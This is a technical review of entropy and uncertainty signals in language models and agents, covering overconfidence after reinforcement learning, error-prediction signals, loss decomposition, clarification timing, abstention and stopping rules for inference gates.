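Training can make language models overconfident too. Many reasoning models go through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable.

Suppose that, on one kind of two-choice question, the answer a model's knowledge favours is right 60 per cent of the time. If the model gives the favoured answer 60 per cent of the time and the other answer 40 per cent of the time, it is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of cases. If it always gives the favoured answer, it is right in 60 per cent. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving the favoured answer, which cuts entropy from 0.97 bits to zero but raises accuracy by only 8 percentage points.

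Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect in Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off. During training, the model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME problems, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its accuracy rose from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent. The table gives combined results for five sets of mathematics problems.

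| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Expected calibration error, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| AUROC, confidence that the model states in words | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The calibration error fell because accuracy rose by more than confidence. But confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for a gate. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, so a threshold set before training would trigger deeper inference on far fewer answers afterwards.

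Ma and colleagues measure overconfidence with a version of the calibration error that counts only answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 with training, so they conclude that training made overconfidence worse. By the formula they give, this error can't be larger than the ordinary calibration error, but after training it is, so they probably calculated it differently.

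They also offer a proof that the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on one solution. But when a question has several correct solutions, spreading the probability over them earns the same reward. Experiments have still found that training tends to remove variety. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes models that become nearly deterministic early in training and give almost identical responses.

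Low entropy does not imply poor accuracy either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares training methods on a 3-billion-parameter model. One method brought average token entropy close to zero a quarter of the way through training, and the model could still solve some test problems. Another method ended with one of the lowest entropies and one of the highest accuracies.

Reasoning at the time of answering can also make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. Each model answered every problem eight times. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose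 from 38 to 51 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

When the models reasoned, the share of problems on which fewer than half their answers were right also fell, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. A gate on answer entropy therefore has fewer errors to catch in a reasoning model, but the remaining wrong answers agree more often.

### How well different signals predict errors

Tan and colleagues compared the main signals on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows each signal's AUROC averaged over the four models and two question sets, calculated from their results. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In the last two rows, a second model also reads the answer, and the score combines a probe on each model.

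| Signal | Repeated errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its own answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probes on two models, same question set | 0.86 | 0.94 |
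| Probes on two models, other question set | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Among the signals that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting scattered errors, but it did worse than chance on repeated ones. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition of a repeated error, which is one on which all the samples agree. It is more informative that every other signal also did worse on repeated errors than on scattered ones. Of all the signals, the probes scored highest on repeated errors, so the activations contain some information about errors that the output does not show.

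Althoubi tested twelve signals on problems that need reasoning, using eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and five mathematics and science benchmarks. Entropy over eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model. The entropy of the answer's own tokens takes almost no extra compute, but its AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the benchmark.

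In a combination of six signals fitted to Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer's tokens counted towards a right answer with reasoning off, but towards a wrong one with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the answer is settled before the model writes it, so the probability mainly reflects how strongly the reasoning pointed to that answer.

Unfamiliar data weakened most of these signals. Agreement among eight answers from Qwen3-8B with reasoning on had an AUROC of 0.92 on the 500 mathematics problems and 0.81 on the other four benchmarks. Combining six signals did no better than agreement alone on benchmarks outside the fitting data. Applying a combination to a different model family mostly preserved the ranking of answers but not the probabilities. A combination fitted to Google's Gemma models had a calibration error of 0.343 on the Olmo models, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo.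 A threshold chosen for one family could therefore trigger deeper inference far too often or too rarely on another.

Multiple-choice questions limit the AUROC of any signal, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6 per cent of the GPQA questions right, and random guessing would get 25 per cent. If it knows some answers and guesses the rest, it knows about 18 per cent of the answers, and 53 per cent of its right answers are lucky guesses. No signal from its output could then score above about 0.74, so its agreement score of 0.61 is less poor than it looks.

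For agents that use tools, the link between entropy and errors also depends on the *harness*, the software that runs the model and passes it tool results. *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on questions about images. With one harness, and also with no harness, the wrong runs included many long ones with low average entropy. With another harness, wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones. A designer who changes the harness would have to recheck the threshold, and perhaps whether to look for high or low entropy.

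### High entropy about wording

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that a few transition words contributed most of a reasoning model's total entropy, while the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing. The average entropy of a passage therefore roughly reflects how many transition words it contains. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) suggests that words such as "Maybe" and "First" have high entropy because several openings would do equally well. In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) also found that a model that interprets images had high entropy on "the" and "is" and low entropy on factual details.

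Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two sources of entropy exactly. They list connectives and formatting tokens and treat everything else as content. If the listed tokens have a total probability s, then

H = H(s) + s · H_con + (1 − s) · H_cont

H(s) measures uncertainty about whether a listed token comes next, H_con measures uncertainty about which listed token, and H_cont measures uncertainty about which content token would come instead.

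Suppose that at the start of a sentence a connective has a probability of one half, eight connectives are equally likely, and the content is almost settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. The total entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 2.08 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 1.77 nats. In the middle of a calculation, a connective has a probability of only 0.02 and the content has an entropy of 1.34 nats, so the total is about 1.45 nats. A gate with a threshold of 1.5 nats would fire at the start of the sentence and miss the uncertain calculation.

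Connectives and formatting made up 26 to 41 per cent of the highest-entropy fifth of positions in models trained on mathematics or on the output of a larger reasoning model. The share was 19 to 24 per cent in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and at most 3 per cent in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. Function words such as "the" are counted as content in these figures. Formatting can matter in itself. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that paragraph breaks made up only 2 to 3 per cent of positions in wrong solutions to competition problems, but that 18 to 35 per cent of the most uncertain positions were within two tokens of a break.

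*ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even where they mark an important change in the reasoning. This is one reason its method averages entropy over several tokens. For example, if a solution has just concluded that a box has a length of −3 centimetres, "But" is an obvious next word. The mistake came earlier, possibly at a token that also had low entropy. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

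Uncertainty about connectives can matter. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) finds that its entropy monitor mostly flags words such as "the", "so", "but" and "maybe", and treats these as useful places to intervene because they often come where the reasoning could change direction. Papamichalis and Ruane found some support for this in one reasoning model, where the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content word. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that studies disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark real alternatives or only general uncertainty.

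Two tests suggest that entropy and hesitant words in a text are weak predictors of whether the answer is right. Althoubi found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on the 500 mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.81. The AUROC fell to 0.47 after adjusting for text length, so the count was mostly measuring length.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, had three models each write five solutions to every problem and picked the one with the lowest entropy. Averaged over the models and four mathematics benchmarks, the chosen solution was correct 39.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.7 per cent for one picked at random. With ten solutions from Qwen3-8B on competition problems, the lowest-entropy solution was correct 56 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a random pick.

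### Remedies and what they cost

Resampling removes most false alarms caused by differences in wording, because it compares final answers. It is also good at catching errors that vary between samples, but it can't find errors the model repeats, and generating the extra answers takes several times the computation of a single answer. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options between samples helps and adds little computation. According to Althoubi, the accuracy of the majority answer in Ding's audit fell from 50 to 29 per cent when the options were reordered, so part of the agreement between samples was a preference for certain positions.

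A different model is more likely to disagree with a confident error than the model that made it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B also repeated a wrong answer on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. But Ding found that GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than chance would predict, at least for the two smaller pairs of models. The different kinds of question may explain part of the gap, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers.

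Disagreement also raises false alarms when only the second model is wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions, give the same wrong answer on two of them, and make their other mistakes on different questions. They disagree on 36 questions. These include 18 of the first model's 20 errors, but the first model was right on the other 18. The system must also run the second model on every question.

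Probes add almost no computation once trained, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's activations. They may also fail after reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues trained a related classifier, which uses token statistics instead of activations, and its AUROC was only 0.58 on the model trained with reinforcement learning. Adding a probe on a second model helps, and a larger second model helps more. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.88 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The second model only has to read the answer, but if it is ten times as large, reading a short answer can take more computation than the first model used to write it.

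A model can also be trained to state its confidence more accurately. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-8B state a confidence after each answer and rewarded it, separately from the answer, for matching a mixture of whether that answer was right and the share of right answers among eight attempts. Accuracy was 60.8 per cent, about the same as with ordinary training, and the calibration error was 0.128 instead of 0.248. On the 2024 AIME, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for token probabilities after ordinary training. This method requires retraining the model. The mathematics model was trained on mathematics problems and the coding model on coding problems, so the results don't show whether the stated confidence is reliable on unfamiliar subjects.

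None of these signals measures how many confident errors still get through. The system can estimate this by running deeper inference on a random sample of the answers the gate would have kept. If deeper inference takes ten times the computation of the first pass, checking 5 per cent of confident answers adds, on average, half a first pass per confident answer. In Sun's test, DeepSeek-v3.2 gave 4,685 confident answers, of which about 510 were wrong. A random 5 per cent would be 234 answers, enough to estimate the 11 per cent error rate to within about 4 percentage points. Estimating it to within 2 points would take about 930 answers.

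These margins hold only if the right answers are known. If answers are checked only against the deeper pass, the check finds only the errors that the deeper pass corrects. Sun gained about 38 right answers by retrying all 4,685 confident questions, so most of the 510 errors either remained or were offset by right answers that became wrong. Such a check estimates how much accuracy the threshold loses, which a designer needs to know to set it, but it can greatly underestimate the number of confident errors. Estimating that number requires people, or some other independent source, to check part of the random sample.

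## Uncertainty that more computation cannot remove

High entropy can correctly reflect uncertainty that deeper inference cannot reduce. For example, a model that gives 50/50 odds on a fair coin flip can't improve its prediction with more computation. A short derivation shows how much computation can reduce a model's uncertainty, and why an entropy gate can't measure that amount.

### Two parts of the loss

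*Log loss* scores a set of probabilities by the surprisal of the answer that turns out to be right. The loss is 0.32 bits if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8, and 2.32 bits if it gave a probability of 0.2.

Let p₁ to pₙ be the best belief that the evidence allows, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would reach from the same evidence. Let q₁ to qₙ be the model's own probabilities. The expected loss is then

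L = −(p₁ log₂ q₁ + … + pₙ log₂ qₙ)

Each −log₂ q equals −log₂ p + log₂(p/q). Substituting this and collecting the terms gives

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the best belief p, and D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's belief q from p. Further computation on the same evidence changes q but not p, so at best it reduces the divergence to zero and leaves a loss of H(p).

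Suppose the evidence on a two-answer question supports 50/50, but the model assigns 80/20. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 2.32 = 1.32 bits. The best belief has an entropy of 1 bit, so computation can remove only 0.32 bits. The gate measures the entropy of the model's belief, which is 0.72 bits. If deeper inference brings the model to 50/50, the loss falls but the measured entropy rises to 1 bit. A gate that repeats deeper inference until entropy drops below 0.6 bits would then never stop on this question.

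| Best belief | Model's belief | Entropy at the gate (bits) | Expected loss (bits) | Loss that computation can remove (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 80/20 | 0.72 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100/0 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gate gives the same reading for the last three rows, although more computation can remove all of the loss in one and none in another. Calibration doesn't solve this problem. A model that gives 50/50 odds on every yes-or-no arithmetic question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but working through the sums would remove all its uncertainty.

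More accurate probabilities don't always produce better answers. When the evidence supports two answers equally, the model is right half the time whether it assigns them 80/20 or 50/50. Correcting 80/20 to 50/50 matters if the system can decline to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −2 and declining 0. At 80/20 the calculated expected score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the system answers, but the true expected score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. At 50/50 it would decline, which raises its average score by half a point.

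New evidence changes p itself and on average lowers its entropy, H(p). The system must also retain that evidence. For example, AMOR's attention could not recover items that its recurrent network had already lost.

### Four causes and their remedies

Each question in the next table could leave a model at 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished computation | Is 391 a prime number? | Reason for longer |
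| Missing fact | Is the museum open today? | Search or observe |
| Ambiguous request | "Move me to a later flight", which could mean later that day or later that week | Ask the user |
| Chance or an unsettled question | Will this coin land heads? | Report the uncertainty |

Only the question of whether 391 is prime needs more thought (it is 17 × 23). On the other questions, longer reasoning can still lower entropy by making the model settle on a guess. Similarly, when a sentence has two sound readings, more parsing cannot show which one the writer meant.

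A model should report its uncertainty about both chance events and unsettled questions, but in different ways. For a fair coin, it can state odds that nobody would dispute. Bogdan separates such cases from those where the reliability of any prior is in doubt, such as one-off events with no historical parallel or moral questions with no settled framework. In the latter cases, answering "50 per cent" suggests a precision that the model doesn't have, and explaining what the answer depends on is more useful.

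A single entropy threshold can't choose among these remedies. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument for software that classifies facial expressions. An ambiguous face and a photograph unlike the training data both produce high uncertainty, so a threshold on one number rejects both. The paper's system instead calculates two numbers and uses them to send unfamiliar images to a person, report ambiguous faces as ambiguous, and label the rest.

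### Asking the user or checking the facts

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar split to agents that use software tools to handle customer requests. At each step, its system, PROUR, decides whether to act, ask the user or look something up.

1. A language model writes five guesses at what the user wants.
2. For each guess, it estimates the probabilities of the possible next actions.
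3. A program averages the five distributions and splits the entropy of the average into two parts: the disagreement between the guesses, and the average entropy that remains within each guess.
4. If the disagreement is above 0.25, the agent asks the user. If not, and the remaining entropy is above 0.20, it checks the facts with tools that can't change anything. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the agent has two equally likely guesses about what the user means by the request for a later flight. If one guess always leads to a search of today's flights and the other to a search of Friday's, the total entropy is 1 bit. All of it comes from disagreement between the guesses, so the agent asks the user. If the agent is instead equally likely to choose either of two bookings on the account under both guesses, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement, so the agent looks up the bookings.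 PROUR considers uncertainty about the user first because the right fact to look up may depend on what the user wants.

The user did not have most of the missing information. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, and found that 89.1 per cent concerned facts such as the state of an order or the company's rules. The next table gives average results for an agent built on Qwen3-8B.

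| Method | Tasks completed (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.40 | 28.90 |
| Checks facts only | 22.85 | 30.70 |
| Asks the user only | 25.15 | 23.20 |
| Language model chooses between asking, checking and acting | 25.75 | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 28.17 | 21.33 |

Most of the gain did not depend on the entropy calculation. PROUR's lead over a language model that chose for itself was four of the 115 retail tasks and less than one of the 50 airline tasks. Low uncertainty also did not mean success. PROUR's average uncertainty fell from 0.58 to 0.11 over the first 16 steps, yet more than 70 per cent of its tasks failed. When the agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, PROUR raised the completion rate from 37.1 to 48.2 per cent.

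### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes a way to choose between searching for documents and reasoning for longer. It gives two questions about football coaches as examples. A model may have seen hardly any text about the coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small club, so it needs to look the answer up. The training text links several coaches with Chelsea, including Thomas Tuchel, Graham Potter and Enzo Maresca, so reasoning could help the model list the candidates and pick the latest.

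The design uses two probes on the model's hidden states, or internal activations, as it processes the question.

- One predicts how often the fact occurs in the model's training text. A low count means missing knowledge, and the system searches for documents.
- The other predicts the entropy of the different versions of the fact in that text. High entropy means ambiguous or conflicting knowledge, and the system reasons for longer.

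If neither signal passes its threshold, the model answers directly. One signal can pass when the other does not. If the training text names four coaches equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If it names only one coach, in only two documents, the entropy is zero although the model has probably not learned the fact, so a gate that used only this entropy would not trigger a search.

Dey and colleagues tested two measures for deciding when Llama-2-7B should search while answering a set of factual questions. Using semantic entropy raised accuracy by 5.9 points over never searching and by 3.3 points over always searching, while using a score based on token entropies raised it by 4.7 and 2.1 points. This is evidence that searching only when uncertain can beat searching every time. Dey and colleagues report no results for the hidden-state probes or for the choice between searching and reasoning,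 so it is still unknown whether the split improves answers.

The proposed split also uses reasoning for both ambiguous questions and conflicting knowledge, but "Who coaches Rovers?" could refer to several clubs, and only the user knows which. Reasoning can't supply facts newer than the training data either. If Chelsea has changed coach since the model was trained, the model can pick the latest name in that data with high confidence and be wrong.

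After a search, the system faces the same choice again with a less reliable signal, because documents can make a model confident in a wrong answer. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) therefore tracks the quality of the evidence, conflicts between sources and whether the question is answerable, instead of relying on one confidence score.

### When models ask for clarification

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to unclear requests by whether the agent asks the user, states an assumption and carries on, or misses the problem. Stating an assumption is reasonable when the work is easy to redo, because it causes the user no trouble unless the assumption proves wrong.

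Models differ widely in how often they ask for missing information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with some information removed, along with a tool for questioning a simulated user. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models did ask, the first question came late, on average 43 per cent of the way through the run for GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Claude. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

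To measure the effect of asking late, the researchers switched off the asking tool and supplied the missing information themselves at fixed points. They set these points as percentages of the number of actions the model needed with complete instructions. The table gives the probability that at least one of three runs succeeds on a benchmark of short tool-use tasks.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
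|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| An input, such as the data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it at the halfway point, around when the models tended to ask, added only 0.04 to the success rate. These averages come from small groups of 5 to 28 model-task pairs for each kind of information. The pattern also varies with the task. On software repairs, supplying a missing rule still helped at 90 per cent, with a success rate of 0.68 compared with 0.56 without it.

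A gate based on uncertainty about the next action can detect ambiguity in a request too late. An agent preparing a quarterly report may not know whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters, but it opens the same files first either way. Entropy over the next action stays low until the two readings require different steps, and by then the best time to ask may have passed. Comparing the complete plans that follow from each reading would reveal the ambiguity sooner, but it requires more computation at the start.

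An agent that often asks for clarification may still ask when it doesn't need to, or ask questions that don't help. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent to ask useful questions. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague requests, and it judged correctly whether a question was necessary in 83.95 per cent of all requests, vague or complete. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably on the second measure. An agent that always asks would score 100 per cent on the first measure but would also question every user whose request was already clear. *AM-Bench* (2026), which removes information from 48 agent tasks, found that agents' questions varied in how likely they were to make up for the missing information. Changing the harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's.

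### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

"A train travels at 80 kilometres an hour. How far does it go?" has no answer, because the question doesn't give the time. Reasoning can't supply the missing premise, but *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on such questions, often after identifying the gap early on. Models without a reasoning mode gave shorter answers and identified the problem quickly. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) reports a similar effect for flawed premises, with answer-length ratios of 3.9 for o3-mini and 2.7 for DeepSeek-R1.

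In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model recognised that information was missing and how often it declined to answer. They then trained two models to write whether they judged a question answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if not. They also prompted the original models to check for missing information first.

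| Model | Version | Recognised the gap (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Tokens per reply | Correct on complete questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 2,606 | 91.8 |
| | Prompted | 56.5 | 52.7 | 715 | 89.1 |
| | Trained | 88.7 | 88.5 | 349 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | Original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 2,839 | 97.5 |
| | Prompted | 72.8 | 65.8 | 960 | 94.0 |
| | Trained | 72.9 | 72.4 | 343 | 93.4 |

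When the original models recognised the gap in a question, they still answered more than half the time. For Qwen3-30B, a sentence or two in the prompt improved recognition as much as training did, and training mainly made the model act on what it had recognised. But the trained models scored 4 to 5 points lower on complete questions, partly because they declined some that they could have answered.

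Entropy might not have flagged the unanswerable questions. The original model's average token entropy on them was 0.36, compared with 0.63 after training. Gu and colleagues conclude that the original model was overconfident, but the two averages cover very different texts. Long replies probably contain many routine calculation steps with almost no entropy, which would lower the average whether or not the model was sure of its answer.

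### An agent that explored until its uncertainty fell

Agents in an unfamiliar environment can gather the missing evidence by acting. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) describes AERA, an agent built for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. This agent is unrelated to the sampling gate of the same name by Wang and colleagues.

At each step, a language model writes a hypothesis about how the game works, a note on what is still uncertain, and an action to try. The agent keeps exploring while uncertainty is above a threshold. Once uncertainty falls below the threshold, the agent tests the hypothesis with one to three actions, makes a plan and carries it out. If a result is unexpected, the agent goes back to exploring. The table gives the uncertainty at each exploring step in five games.

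| Game | Uncertainty at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 0.951 | Won on the first try |
| SB26 | 0.381 | Not won |
| CD82 | 0.951, 0.799, 1.000, 0.996, 0.996 | Not won |
| TU93 | 0.799, 0.709, 1.000 | Not won |
| R11L | 0.381, 0.834, 0.834, 0.834 | Not won |

In CD82, uncertainty stayed near its maximum, so the agent kept probing and never reached the planning stage. In R11L, uncertainty rose from 0.381 to 0.834 after a probe. According to *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026), such a rise may mean that the task itself is ambiguous or that the agent failed to organise its evidence.

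Both games could be won. When Liew showed the model the effects of the available actions beforehand, it won CD82 in all three runs. The missing fact was therefore obtainable, but the agent's own probes had not produced it. Liew classifies R11L among the public games that a single action can win. An uncertainty reading that does not fall can thus mean that the agent is running the wrong experiments.

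The case is weak evidence about entropy itself. It covers five games and a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The program calculates uncertainty from the length of the model's note about what is uncertain, so the values are not entropies. The same values recur in different games (0.951 in FT09 and CD82, 0.381 in SB26 and R11L), which suggests that the model wrote notes of the same length, and possibly the same wording, regardless of the game. The only win came at high uncertainty and by luck, when the first action the model tried won the game.

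The uncertainty rule brought no clear benefit either. An agent limited to one probe won two of the five games, while the agent with a longer allowance won one. Across all 25 public games, Liew measured slightly higher real token entropy in the four games the agent won (0.097 nats per token) than in the other 21 (0.079). Liew also found that simple tricks, such as repeating one action up to 200 times, could win nearly all the public games, so the games are a poor test of exploration.

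*Grounded in Imagination* (Li, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefAct, a planner for household robots that writes down open questions with possible answers and a probability for each. It pairs each answer with an action that would test it and the result to expect if the answer is right. If the robot looks for chocolate in the cabinet and finds the cabinet empty, the planner rules out that answer and raises the probability that the chocolate is on the shelf. On 240 simulated household tasks, BeliefAct completed 86.7 per cent and took 61.4 rounds on average, compared with 65.3 to 71.7 rounds for four other planners. With a limit of 60 rounds, it completed 75.0 per cent, against 65.0 to 67.5 per cent for the others. If the planner can't find an action that would settle a question, that is a reason to ask someone or leave the question open, though Li and colleagues did not test this use.

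### Stopping a gate that keeps firing

A gate that rechecks entropy after each round of deeper inference can loop forever on any question where even the best belief has entropy above the threshold. The simplest protection is to cap the number of rounds. Suppose 5 per cent of questions are unanswerable and each deeper round takes ten times the computation of the first pass. A cap of three rounds then limits the waste to 1.5 first passes per question, averaged over all questions, and a cap of one round limits it to 0.5.

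Testing several caps on the number of uncertainty checks, using examples with known results, shows where more checks stop helping. When Li, Zhang and colleagues varied PROUR's cap in one task, the completion rate rose from 18.4 per cent to 29.4 per cent at a cap of 16 checks. Higher caps used more computation and slightly lowered the completion rate. The researchers attribute this drop to redundant evidence building up.

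A cap sets the same limit for every question. A more selective rule stops when a round leaves the model's belief unchanged, whatever the entropy. In the earlier example, the first round moves the model from 80/20 to 50/50, a belief change of 0.32 bits. The second round leaves it at 50/50, so the system stops, whereas an entropy threshold of 0.6 bits would start a third round. The rule can stop too early if the belief stays the same for one round but would have changed in the next. Requiring two unchanged rounds reduces that risk but adds a round. If the system estimates its belief from a few sampled answers, it also has to ignore small changes caused by sampling alone.

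The most direct rule is to stop when the next step has no positive value of computation. Di Gioia's agent works this way, so it would stop immediately on a coin toss. The penalty for a query also rises with elapsed time, so the agent must eventually stop. With five possible diagnoses, a query can lower entropy by at most 1.61 nats. The time penalty alone reaches 1.61 after 322 time units, so the agent stops by then even if the tests never settle the diagnosis.

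In the medical simulation, the agent stopped after 14.5 time units on average and scored 93.0 out of 100 for patient viability. Greedy agents scored 60.2 when they stopped below an entropy of 0.17 nats and 50.9 when they stopped after three tests. They scored lower mainly because they chose slow scans over quick blood tests. The agent had an accurate model of what each test would reveal, and every agent found the right diagnosis in every run, so the simulation did not include a case that no test could settle.

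If longer reasoning doesn't change its belief, the system can search for documents, then ask the user if those don't help. When the goal is unclear, the timing results support asking first. After trying every remedy, the system should answer and state any remaining uncertainty. It should give the odds for a coin flip, the assumption behind its answer to an unclear request, or the facts that would decide an unsettled question.
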